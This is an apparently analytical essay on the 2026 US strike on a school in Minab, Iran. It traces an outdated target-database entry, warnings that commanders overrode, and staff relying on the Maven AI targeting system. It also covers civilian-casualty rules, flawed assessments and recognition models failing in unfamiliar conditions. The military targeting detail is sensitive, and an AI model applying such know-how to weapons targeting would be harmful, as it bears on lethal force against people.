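### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building had once been part of the base. The New York Times compared satellite images and found that the two were fenced off from each other sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building had disappeared and three public entrances had opened. A sports field had been painted on the asphalt, and the walls were now blue and pink.

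The American record did not change. People briefed on the inquiry told the newspaper that the data sent to CENTCOM by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps to develop targets, still included a code marking the building as a military target. CENTCOM officers then used that data to create the coordinates for the strike. Unlike in Belgrade, where an officer had put the right name on the wrong building, the coordinates at Minab apparently led to the building in the file, but the file described what the building had been at least ten years earlier.

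Such records sit in a database called MIDB. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, the database dates from the 1980s and people still enter much of the data by hand. Its automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

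dolos, in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, a commentator's newsletter, offers a guess about how the entry survived. The whole compound may have had a single reference number in MIDB. If so, a fence across the compound would have changed nothing in the database until an analyst noticed it and split the entry in two.

Analysts had little reason to look. In Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former senior defence official explains that specialists designate a building as a target years in advance, with several layers of oversight, but may not review it again until somebody considers a strike. The DIA had also given less attention to Iran's navy than to its missiles, or to China and North Korea, according to The New York Times.

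One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, and the information never reached the commanders, The Decoder reports. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database.

Better software could have matched the note's location to the entry in MIDB and alerted whoever maintained that entry. An analyst would still have had to examine the site, because changes reported at a military base may mean a new barracks. After the correction, software could have updated every list that contained the old entry. Both the matching and the updating are routine for a computer, and the process seems to have failed at the matching.

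The Decoder also reports that the building came up for review several times without anyone updating the database. Repeated reviews are less reassuring than they sound. If each reviewer has an independent chance c of noticing an error, the chance that it survives n reviews is

(1 − c)ⁿ

If each review independently caught half of the errors, an invented figure, only one error in eight would survive three reviews. But if all three reviewers check the target against the same wrong database entry, they will probably all approve it, and the second and third reviews will add almost nothing. In Belgrade, the planners' approval added no protection because they relied on the CIA's identification instead of making their own.

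Old pictures do not fully explain the mistake either. The military used seven-year-old images, according to a *New York Times* report that The Decoder cites, so they dated from about 2019. By then the fence had been standing for at least three years. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed the coloured walls and a football pitch. If these dates are right, newer pictures might have added little. Somebody needed to check whether the label still matched the pictures.

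### Warnings and a short schedule

Three sources told CNN that senior officers had received messages saying the target intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*, 2026). The targets still went onto a strike list shortly before the attack. The platform on which staff develop targets had built-in alerts about old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two of Cohen's sources said that commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this directly contributed to the strike on the school.

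If that is correct, software had already done part of its job at Minab, and people overrode it. But an age warning is easy to override when almost every target has one. Suppose that each year a share μ of the buildings on a list changes use and nobody corrects the entries. After a years, the share of wrong entries is

w = 1 − e^(−μa)

The numbers in this example are invented. If μ is half a percent, w is 3.4 percent after seven years, so 34 entries on a list of 1,000 targets would be wrong. Suppose that 800 entries, including all 34, are old enough to trigger a warning, and that an analyst needs two hours to check each one. Finding the 34 errors would then take 1,600 hours. A program that looked for contradictions, such as a school listed at the address of a supposed barracks, might flag 60 entries, which would take 120 hours to check, and catch 20 of the errors. Warnings about contradictions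 would miss some errors, but they are much harder to ignore because each gives a specific reason to doubt the record of a particular building.

The military had many targets to check. Hundreds of new locations were added to lists of potential targets in the weeks before the attack, according to *Washington Post* reporting in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. It was unclear whether the school was one of them. The Decoder cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that US forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days.

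Former military leaders told Albergotti (2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*) that reviewers normally look over planned targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice anything odd, they can ask for a computer comparison of satellite images. The experts he interviewed did not know whether anyone had asked for one at Minab. A more formal process, called target vetting, tests the intelligence behind a target, but it is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. The Decoder reports that CENTCOM reviewed its targets, but it is unclear whether that included vetting.

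Later steps in the process were unlikely to expose the error. In some of these steps, a specialist matches targets with weapons, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes, and planners turn the database into a war plan and then into orders (Defense One, 2026). If the file describes the target as a naval facility, the specialist chooses a weapon and the lawyer assesses the attack on that basis. Albergotti's sources said the building would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school.

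The schedule matters less for a building than for a moving car. The Kabul strike cell feared losing the white Corolla, but the building in Minab would have been in the same place a day later. Commanders had a real military reason for haste, because they wanted to hit many targets at once while they still had surprise, but that reason applies more strongly to missile launchers and senior officers than to a building listed in an out-of-date file as part of a naval base. CENTCOM could have delayed strikes on the targets with the oldest records until somebody had looked at recent pictures of them.

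### Human error and reliance on AI

Maven's part in the strike is the most disputed point. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, as combining radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Maven also proposes which unit should strike a target and with what weapon. It uses Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. According to The Decoder, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The New York Times writes that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both may be describing the same work, since suggesting a target can mean anything from finding a new building to moving an old entry up a list.

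In March, officials mostly blamed people. Investigators had examined whether AI or other data-processing software caused the mistake, but officials told The New York Times that this was unlikely and that they thought it was a common kind of human error in war. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting told the *Washington Post*, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. Albergotti, writing for the news site Semafor, argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in much more information than human analysts can, and even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. He wrote that the military mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the base at Minab was a fixed target that it had long known about.

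*How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a longer list of causes that Bloomberg reported in September. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's findings told Bloomberg that investigators had identified outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

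In an American press report of 19 September, US officials said that some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on potential targets, 凤凰网 reports. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. The staff and the company apparently had different ideas about who was checking the records, and possibly neither was checking them.

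Both accounts can therefore be true. People put the building on the target list and failed to correct the entry. The classification probably predates the fence, which was there by 2016, the year before the Maven programme began, so AI is very unlikely to have caused that part of the error. Reliance on AI would help explain why nobody found the error in February 2026. An analyst who believes the software has checked the entry against recent images has less reason to look at them. Experiments in other settings have measured this tendency, known as automation bias.

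On this reading, the staff trusted a check that Maven apparently did not perform, rather than accepting a wrong answer from an AI model. CENTCOM had AI on the first day of the war, and the school was still on its list. Albergotti may be right that a program would have found the school if it had been told to compare the entry with public listings.

The reports are harder to reconcile about warnings. If the targeting platform displayed alerts about old data, as CNN's sources say, it is odd that staff were also waiting for Maven to flag it. Senior officers may have dismissed the alerts while more junior staff relied on the software. Or the alerts may have concerned only the age of the intelligence, while staff expected Maven to find contradictions in it. The alerts may also have come from a different program. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right until the Pentagon publishes its inquiry.

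Even if Maven recommended the site, it may not have misread the school as a base. dolos, who doubts that AI caused the mistake, suggests that Maven may have pulled recommendations from a database of targets that people had already validated. In that case, Maven helped to move an old error from the database to a strike list. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own and that human commanders decide on strikes, according to The Yeshiva World. That is compatible with Bloomberg's report, since a commander can approve a recommendation that nobody has checked properly.

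It is hard to say how much difference Maven made. The planners in 1999 had no AI, and they also trusted somebody else to have verified the target. With older tools, CENTCOM might have attacked the school anyway, because the entry was wrong and the officers were in a hurry. Or it might have prepared fewer targets for the first day, and might then have left the school for later or reviewed it more carefully. Defense One argues that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate the steps. Cooper said that AI helped his planners do hours or days of work in seconds. If they used the time saved to produce more targets instead of checking them, Maven contributed to the deaths even if every part of it worked as designed.

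The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026) holds the Pentagon responsible in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*. She compares Minab to the attacks on the Kunduz hospital and on Ahmadi's car in Kabul, which the US military had also called tragic and which also came from preventable mistakes. The comparison is fair for the old database entry. It also fits the reliance on Maven, because officers decided how to use the software and how long people would have to check its output. The year before, the administration had also sidelined a plan to reduce civilian deaths, ProPublica reports.

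### What the military changed in Maven

After the strike, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military uses more public information in targeting and has tightened its procedures for updating information on planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

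These changes seem well suited to catching errors like the one at Minab. Maven now does roughly what some CENTCOM staff had reportedly assumed it already did. The school was in public listings, so checking against them could have flagged the error without any new intelligence. But no published test shows how often the new version finds such errors or how many false alarms it produces. The list of changes also comes from the organisations whose system was criticised.

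Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases on its own. Suppose it flags a building, an analyst confirms that it is a school, and CENTCOM takes it off that week's strike list. Unless somebody also corrects the entry in MIDB, the school remains a military target in the official record. The next list drawn from that record could include the school again, so Maven would have to catch the same error each time, and a planner who used MIDB without Maven would get no warning.

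Letting the software rewrite the record would be risky because anyone can add a false school to an online map. An enemy who knew that Maven deleted targets on that basis could quickly protect every barracks in the country by marking them as schools. It would be safer for the software to suspend the target, blocking an attack on any building with an unresolved contradiction in its records until a named analyst had examined it. Only the analyst could change the entry in MIDB. For a fixed target such as the Minab building, a false alarm would usually only delay the attack. Commanders would probably want a way around the block in emergencies, but if they could also use it for "expediency", the military would be no better protected against out-of-date records than it was in February.

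### When software finds the error and when it spreads it

A cross-check works only if the second source is independent of the first. A strike list drawn from MIDB will always agree with MIDB. Public maps, school registers and websites are useful because the people who write them have never seen the military's files, but they are incomplete. A new clinic or a school that has moved into a private house may not appear on any map, so a missing listing is weak evidence that a building is military. Coverage is likely to be worst in poor and rural areas and where fighting has recently forced people to move.

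The value of change detection depends on the date of the older image. For Minab, the published dates suggest these results:

| Older image | Newer image | What a program would probably find |
|---|---|---|
| 2013, before the fence | 2019 | A new fence and entrances, missing watchtowers and a painted sports field |
| 2013, before the fence | 2026 | The same changes |
| 2019 | 2026 | Little or nothing, because the school was already there |

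If the program had compared the latest picture with the one in the target file, it could have reported no change, and a reviewer could have taken that to confirm the building was still a base. The older image should date from when an analyst last established what the building was, so the database has to store that date separately from the date of the latest picture. Old files may not include that date.

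A program can also detect a change without identifying the reason for it. A new fence may mean that the navy has given up a building or that it wants to guard it better. The sports field is stronger evidence, although a military base may have one too. The field, the coloured walls, the separate entrances and the business listing would together have been enough to make a careful analyst doubt the label. Software that showed these facts on one screen would have saved the analyst time, which was probably the scarcest resource in the last days before the war.

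Automation is most reliable against errors that break a simple rule, such as a target at the controller's own position. It can also catch many out-of-date entries when the correct information exists in another accessible source. It can do little about a change that nobody has recorded or photographed. Some remedies need no AI. Linking the analyst's tool to MIDB would have been ordinary database work, and having that link seven years before the attack on the school might have prevented it.

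Software spreads the error when it treats an entry as a fact and only speeds up the work that follows. If N is the number of targets, w the share with wrong entries and c the share of those errors that reviewers catch, the number of attacks on the wrong place is

N × w × (1 − c)

If software speeds up target preparation without lowering the error rate, reviewers have to catch a larger share of the errors to keep the number of wrong targets from rising. In an invented example, staff prepare 200 targets, 3 percent of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors. On average, 1.2 wrong targets get through. If software helps the same staff prepare 1,000 targets in the same time and reviewers still catch 80 percent of the errors, six wrong targets get through. To keep the number at 1.2, they would have to catch 96 percent, with a fifth of the time for each target.

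An autonomous weapon would not solve this problem by itself. A missile given the Minab entry as its target would fly to the school, and if its designers had it check only that a building stood at those coordinates, the school would pass the check. A camera and an image-recognition program could in principle have looked for the sports field during the approach. But images showing the field had been available for years, and a computer on the ground could have examined them long before the launch.

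## Rules, staffing and failure to learn

Before the strike on the school in Minab, commanders reportedly ignored warnings about old intelligence because they were rushing to supply targets for the start of the war. Armed forces set their schedules, rules and staffing long before any single attack. Civilians can die because of those decisions even when everyone involved in the attack follows instructions, and software that followed the same instructions would not prevent those deaths.

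### How many deaths a force will accept

In the war against ISIS, a US officer could approve a strike that he expected to kill civilians if he thought the military gain justified their deaths. Khan explains in the article on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page that the military did not precisely define a proportionate toll. The expected civilian toll of each strike also had to stay within a fixed limit, the "noncombatant cutoff value". Officials told Khan that they discarded targets above the limit. Hathaway and Khan describe a softer rule, under which such a strike needed approval from a higher authority.

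Approval from senior officials can be easy to get. The *New York Times* reported in July 2003 that during that year's invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed the defence secretary's consent for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved all of them.

An invented example shows how much depends on the limit. Suppose a force has 100 possible targets and expects no civilian deaths at 60 of them, two at each of 25, eight at each of ten and 20 at each of the last five.

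| Highest forecast allowed per attack | Attacks | Civilian deaths forecast in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 5 | 85 | 50 |
| 10 | 95 | 130 |
| 20 | 100 | 230 |

Raising the limit from five to ten adds only ten attacks but 80 deaths. The planners foresee all of these deaths, so a program that forecast casualties perfectly would prevent none of them.

The definition of a target also matters, partly because it changes the forecast of civilian deaths. Suppose four men, two women and two children are in a house, and analysts have identified one of the men as a fighter. The forecast should be seven civilian deaths, and a limit of five would rule out the strike. If the force counts every man of fighting age as a fighter, the forecast falls to four and the strike can go ahead. The official record will then also show four civilian deaths instead of seven.

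Choices about weapons can have similar effects. Khan reports that in Mosul in 2016, a bomb aimed at one car hit three and killed three civilians, partly because the officer who approved the strike was saving more precise weapons for other strikes. Lewis and Ilachinski found a comparable problem in artillery doctrine. To protect their own troops, gunners fire the first rounds past the target, away from those troops, then adjust their aim back towards it. That works on an empty battlefield, but in a city the first rounds may land on homes. An automated gun that followed the doctrine would fire them at the same place.

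### The self-defence shortcut

Staff vetted planned strikes at length, sometimes after filming the target for weeks, but most strikes against ISIS were hurried. When friendly troops were in danger, the strike cell often relied on a quick look at live video instead of a formal casualty estimate. That is reasonable when troops are about to be overrun, but it also gives people who want a fast strike a reason to claim self-defence.

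A secret cell called Talon Anvil carried out a significant portion of the air war in Syria. Dave Philipps, one of the *New York Times* reporters who exposed it, said in a radio interview carried by WVAS that a small group had worked out how to "sidestep all those safeguards". The cell served a special operations task force that mostly advised Syrian allies and usually stayed well behind the front line. But an Air Force officer who had reviewed the task force's air strikes told the newspaper that by late 2018 it was claiming self-defence for about 80 percent of them.

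The Times of Israel's *Covert US army unit tasked with fighting IS repeatedly killed civilians* reports that some current and former officials defended the unit, calling the deaths collateral damage, while others said it had got around the rules. Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells*, a reply to the reporting, contrasts how the United States fights with how Russia does, which has deliberately bombed hospitals and markets in Syria. The contrast is fair, but it doesn't settle whether the unit used the self-defence label honestly. An Army review later found that the commander responsible for the unit's most notorious strike, in March 2019, had not broken the law of war.

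The 80 percent figure does not prove abuse, because the label also covered the defence of allied forces, who were on the offensive and often under fire. But a force that uses an emergency procedure for four strikes in five has in effect made it the normal procedure, and the stricter review then protects few people.

According to Lewis and Ilachinski, some air strikes in Afghanistan began when troops were under fire and continued after the danger had passed, without approval under the stricter rules for offensive attacks. Commanders then told troops to deal only with the immediate threat and to get approval before going after other fighters. Civilian harm from air strikes then fell.

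Self-defence strikes got the least review beforehand and also left the least evidence to examine afterwards. McNerney and colleagues report that planned strikes came with an intelligence file and a casualty estimate, whereas staff assessing civilian casualties from self-defence strikes in Iraq and Syria often had trouble finding even the video.

### Two studies of the Pentagon's records

Khan, in a study for the *New York Times*, and McNerney and colleagues used different methods to examine how the US military assesses civilian casualties, but they reached similar conclusions.

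Khan obtained more than 5,400 pages covering 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments of strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had accepted 216 of the 1,311 reports as credible. Reporters visited the sites of 60 credible cases and about three dozen others. At 35 of the credible sites they found both the exact point of impact and survivors or witnesses, and they checked casualties against death certificates, identity papers and hospital records.

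None of the assessments found wrongdoing, and only one mentioned a possible violation of the rules of engagement. In many cases the command that had approved a strike also assessed it. Captain Bill Urban, a spokesman for US Central Command, replied that an honest mistake is not in itself a reason for discipline and that the military tries to learn from its mistakes. His point about discipline is reasonable, since punishing honest mistakes would discourage people from reporting them. But Khan found few documented attempts to identify causes or lessons.

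Congress ordered the other study in a December 2019 defence law. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, carried it out with CNA. McNerney and colleagues interviewed more than 80 officials, officers, and staff of aid and human rights groups. They collected more than 3,000 assessments, investigation files and other records, and analysed a random sample of them.

They found that the military demanded more proof than its own rules required. Officially, a report was credible if it was "more likely than not" that a strike had harmed civilians, which officials took to mean a probability of 51 percent. When the target was a building, however, assessors often rejected a report unless military video showed casualties. In March 2017, US forces bombed a school in Syria's Raqqa area, believing it held 30 ISIS fighters. The military dismissed reports of civilian deaths because it had no photographs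 or video to confirm them, and reversed that decision only after Human Rights Watch interviewed local people, including victims' relatives.

Video is poor evidence that a building was empty. McNerney and colleagues cite a study of 21 strikes in Afghanistan in 2010 in which ground investigators found civilian casualties. Assessments based on video from the air had missed them in 19 of the 21. Suppose that an assessor, before seeing the video, thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a strike harmed civilians. If video misses such harm nine times in ten and never shows harm that did not happen, the chance after a clear video is

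(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4) = 57 percent

The report should still count as credible. Either a program that applied the 51 percent rule this way or a sentence of guidance to the assessors would correct the error.

Dismissing true reports of civilian harm makes the force look more careful than it is. Before obtaining the Pentagon files, Khan and a sociologist investigated 103 air strikes in part of northern Iraq. One in five had killed a civilian, 31 times the rate the Pentagon claimed, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. That implies an official rate of about one strike in 155. A sample from one area may not represent the whole campaign, but even a much smaller gap would matter, because commanders who believe the official rate have little reason to change anything.

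### Three people for two countries

The office that assessed civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria had about three members in 2020, who also had other duties. If it was the same size during the period Khan studied, it would have had to handle about 70 reports a month. McNerney and colleagues report that members received no formal training and that one official described "constant relearning" as people came and went. In Afghanistan, a captain led the equivalent team in a post meant for a lieutenant colonel, two ranks higher. US Africa Command treated the job as a side duty, and the commands that would fight Russia or China had nobody dedicated to it.

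The records were also poor. Staff sometimes typed strikes into a log by hand, and one operator knew that data was missing but not how much. Some members of the office had no access to the classified network that held the official strike assessments. When the military replaced the software that stored strike video, an official had to fly to another country to get a copy of the old database. After one series of strikes in Iraq, ten people had to reconstruct three days of bombing to find out whether a coalition bomb had hit a particular building.

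An incomplete log can also lead assessors to dismiss true reports. The military rejected many reports because it had no record of a strike at the reported time and place. If the log omits one strike in 20, assessors may never believe a family bombed in one of the missing strikes, however good its evidence is.

Even good investigations did little to help the next unit. Investigators of the Kunduz hospital attack did not compare it with earlier incidents, so they missed that many of its causes had come up before. In 2012 the Army published a list of facts that every casualty investigation should record, but McNerney and colleagues found that investigators were still not following it. A 2016 presidential order committed the government to monitoring trends in civilian casualties. But according to a 2018 Joint Staff review, when the casualty rate in Iraq and Syria rose sharply, the military made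 no specific effort to find out why or to bring it down. Lawrence Lewis of CNA, who analysed the data for that review, told the *New York Times* that the final report left out almost all of his findings.

### What Afghanistan achieved with a spreadsheet

The same military had done much better a few years earlier. In late 2008, US and allied forces in Afghanistan began to record civilian casualties from all their operations. Lewis and Ilachinski write that the original aim was to answer outside allegations. A spreadsheet listed each incident's date, time, place, unit, type of operation and number of people harmed. In 2009 the force assigned more staff to the work, and a team led by CNA began looking for patterns.

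Commanders then changed their directive on air strikes and their guidance for checkpoints. CNA reports that civilian harm fell by 20 percent within a year and kept falling. Harm per operation also fell where CNA could measure it, so fewer operations do not explain the result. The force was also recording cases it would previously have missed, which should have raised the figures.

The evidence has weaknesses. CNA was assessing changes it had helped design, and no comparison force kept the old rules. The war was also changing in other ways, so some of the 20 percent may have had other causes. The force's later corrections are easier to link to their results. In January 2011, CNA noticed that harm rates were rising for several types of operation and told headquarters why. Headquarters quickly changed how it ran those operations, and the rates went back down. They might have fallen without any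 action, but in several other cases a specific change also came before a fall in the kind of harm it addressed.

One of those cases shows how literally people can take a rule. The 2009 directive told leaders to limit air strikes on "residential compounds and other locations likely to produce civilian casualties". Troops became more careful about compounds but continued to call in strikes on groups of people in the open. CNA spotted the pattern, commanders clarified the wording, and casualties from air strikes fell. A program that had learned to limit strikes only on compounds would have needed the same correction, and someone would have had to review its results to find the problem.

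Some units changed their methods more radically. One stopped raiding houses to catch fighters and took a census with local forces instead, which helped it find fighters hiding among the population. Another placed snipers in advance so that it would not need air strikes if it came under fire. Lewis and Ilachinski thought in 2022 that this kind of planning was too open-ended for AI. Today's models could probably suggest such options, but a commander would still have to choose a method that may be slower or less convenient.

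### The 2022 plan and its end

In January 2022, after the Kabul strike and the *New York Times* investigation, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan to make learning from civilian harm permanent. Officials from across the Pentagon wrote it and consulted outside groups, including Airwars, Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross. The plan, published that August, set 11 objectives to meet in stages by 2025.

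GAO's *Civilian Harm* (2024), a review by Congress's auditors, compared the plan with nine earlier studies of civilian harm and found that it took up 61 of their 68 recommendations. The Army was to set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and the Pentagon began to assess the need for 166 full-time posts. According to Allam's *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026), the plan also called for analysts to map civilians' locations in real time.

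GAO also found that some officials who had to carry out the plan did not know what would count as improvement. It recommended setting goals and ways to measure progress, but the Pentagon disagreed. As a result, the plan had no agreed measure of success when the Trump administration ended it in 2025.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had made "lethality" a top priority. In a speech to generals and admirals that September, he attacked "stupid rules of engagement" and promised American troops fewer restrictions. The argument is that extra restrictions make soldiers hesitate, which can endanger them and help the enemy. Staff at US European Command had raised a more practical objection before the plan existed. They told McNerney and colleagues that having to investigate every report would be unworkable in a war between states, because an enemy could flood the system with false ones.

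The war in Afghanistan does not settle the first argument. Civilian casualties fell there after commanders tightened the rules, but deaths among international forces more than doubled between 2008 and 2010. Many more troops arrived in those years and the fighting grew heavier, so the totals can't show whether the rules put soldiers at greater risk. The objection about false reports is a reason to check a sample of the reports in a major war, and checking them would still require trained staff.

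More than a dozen current and former national security personnel told Allam that, besides ending the plan, the administration had allowed lower-ranking officers to authorise lethal force, widened the categories of people and places that troops could attack, exaggerated threats and fired inspectors general. Officials also told her that the plan would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. They may be right, but some of her sources had worked on it, including Wes Bryant, a former targeting specialist who had been a senior adviser in the programme. Without the measures that the auditors had asked for, nobody can say how many people the plan would have saved.

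### What software could record and learn

Keeping a complete log is the easiest of these jobs to automate. Aircraft and weapons already produce most of the necessary data, so a computer could store the time, position, weapon and video of every strike without anyone typing them in. Ten people would not have to reconstruct three days of bombing. Commanders would still have to pay for storage, give the assessors access and keep the files when they changed systems.

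A good log could also help check self-defence claims. In Iraq, GPS receivers automatically tracked the positions of allied troops. A program could use such data to flag any self-defence strike where no friendly unit was within range of the enemy's weapons. Some of the flags would be wrong, because a car bomb can cover several kilometres in minutes. But if most of a unit's self-defence strikes hit targets ten kilometres from anyone they could be defending, its commanders would have good reason to investigate.

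Special operations forces kept such records during the war against ISIS. According to McNerney and colleagues, these forces used their detailed database of strikes to build a training simulation of Syria that included ISIS fighters, civilians and people whose identity was unclear. But special operations troops also ran Talon Anvil, so detailed records do not guarantee restraint.

Software could also do well at searching old cases. Khan and her colleagues searched more than 1,000 assessments for patterns, and a language model could now sort those by cause in hours. After Kunduz, investigators could have used one to find every earlier case in which a crew had matched a vague description to the wrong building. A model could also compare outside allegations with the strike log while allowing for wrong dates and different spellings of a village's name. But it can't find a cause that nobody wrote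 down, and the military fully investigated only a small share of the cases it accepted.

The third use is to correct casualty estimates with the results of real attacks, which militaries do not do at present. The simplest correction multiplies each forecast by

k = civilian deaths that occurred / civilian deaths forecast

Suppose, with invented numbers, that planners forecast 40 deaths over 200 attacks and 120 people die. Then k, the ratio of actual to forecast deaths, is 3, and a limit of five forecast deaths has allowed attacks that kill 15. If the official records contain only 60 of the 120 deaths, the program will calculate a k of 1.5. The corrected limit will still allow attacks that kill ten people, twice the intended maximum.

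This method also fails when the forecast is zero, because three times zero is zero. Many families died in buildings that planners thought were empty. A computer could easily do the arithmetic to correct those forecasts, but investigators would first have to visit a random sample of such buildings after the attacks. If they found 20 dead at 100 sites, the average would be 0.2 deaths per attack. If the limit were applied in whole numbers, this would count as zero, although 1,000 such attacks would kill about 200 people.

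### Will, and a limit that software obeys

Lewis and Ilachinski end their proposals for AI by saying that the rest is "a matter of will". They saw no military trying to acquire equipment because it would protect civilians. Even precision-guided bombs, which can protect civilians, were bought to hit military targets more effectively. Lewis told the *New York Times* that the United States had used its better weapons to carry out attacks in city streets that it might previously have avoided, rather than to lower the risk to civilians.

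The record largely supports them. Forces in Afghanistan learned from a spreadsheet, while those in the later campaign in Iraq and Syria had newer technology and learned less. Software would still make a difference, because commanders need less determination to do something easy. A language model might let an office of three read an archive that it can't get through now. A warning sent automatically every month is also harder to neglect, though the commander who receives it can still do nothing.

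Software would also enforce a force's limit on civilian deaths more strictly. That would protect civilians where officers currently break the rules or use a false label to get around them, if they could not switch the software off. Where the limit is permissive, stricter enforcement could increase civilian deaths. In the example of 100 targets, a limit of ten allows 95 attacks with 130 forecast deaths. If officers doubt and reject five of the ten attacks with a forecast of eight, they prevent 40 of those deaths. A system that automatically approved every attack within the limit would approve those five as well, and the 40 deaths would not be prevented.

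More accurate forecasts would not prevent civilian deaths that the rules allow. Israeli intelligence officers have said they were allowed to accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior militant picked out by Lavender, an AI targeting system. Under that rule, an attack correctly forecast to kill 14 civilians could go ahead.

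## Errors the machine itself makes

Software that looks for targets also makes mistakes, including some that would be unusual for a person. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Maven's algorithms failed to recognise tanks, could not distinguish intact tanks from ones that had lost their turrets, and did badly in snow. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 history of the programme, told The Wire China that detection scores had fallen to between 10 and 30 percent. A newly arrived analyst would also have made mistakes in Ukraine, but snow is unlikely to have stopped them recognising a tank.

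In Ukraine, the machine was very probably worse than a human, at least at first. Kraus (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that a member of the Maven team had assured Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human".

### Unfamiliar conditions

A computer trains a recognition program by adjusting its settings until its answers match the labels on a set of example pictures. The program uses anything in the pictures that helps it match them. If all the pictures come from deserts, it may use pale ground to help recognise a truck. Maven's early algorithms learnt mostly from drone video of the Middle East, and their accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower over the green landscape of the Philippines.

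The change can be small. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the examples of a camera that starts to produce blurred pictures and a sensor mounting that wears out and vibrates.

People also do worse in unfamiliar places, but they usually notice that they are struggling. A program's stated confidence may not fall at all, because it comes from the same learned settings as the answer. It typically compares the labels the program was trained to use and does not measure how far a picture is from the training examples. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described a US Air Force test in which this happened, and Military Times quotes him as saying of the experimental program, "It was confidently wrong." *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article, reports that the program did well at finding a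 missile under perfect conditions and then failed after a small change. It was right about 25 percent of the time, while its stated confidence was 90 percent.

Recognition software has improved since then, but tests from 2026 still find large losses in accuracy when conditions change. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network to name 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images of two simple landscapes, then tested it on images of a factory area, a city and woodland. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) took a detector trained on one collection of heat-camera images and tested it on four others. Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026), in *SULAND_v2*, trained 35 detectors to find dummy landmines in photographs from Italy and tested them on photographs from the United States. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) compared how well detectors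 found drones in clear weather and in artificially added snow, fog and rain.

| Task | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Naming vehicles in radar images | 96.8% correct | 22.8% correct in new landscapes |
| Finding drones with a heat camera | 0.685 | 0.692, 0.619, 0.291 and 0.002 on the four other collections |
| Finding landmines in photographs | 0.908 for the best detector | 0.799 for the best detector |
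| Finding drones in bad weather | Clear weather as the baseline | Missed detections up 15.8 percentage points in snow and 12.7 in fog |

The decimals are average precision scores from 0 to 1, which rise when a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. The tests used different scoring rules, so scores can't be compared across rows.

Detectors do not always fail when conditions change. The heat-camera detector did about as well on two of the new collections as on its own. The collection on which it scored 0.002 was hard even for a detector trained on it, which scored only 0.418. But nobody could have predicted these results from the score of 0.685. The landmine test is also a warning to buyers. The best detector in Italy was not the best in the United States, where the top detector still missed about a third of the mines.

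Snow and fog led to more missed drones but hardly changed false alarms. The effect of a missed detection on civilians depends on what the software is looking for. Missing a tank may prevent an attack, but if software meant to alert a crew to transient civilians misses a family, the crew is left believing the road is empty.

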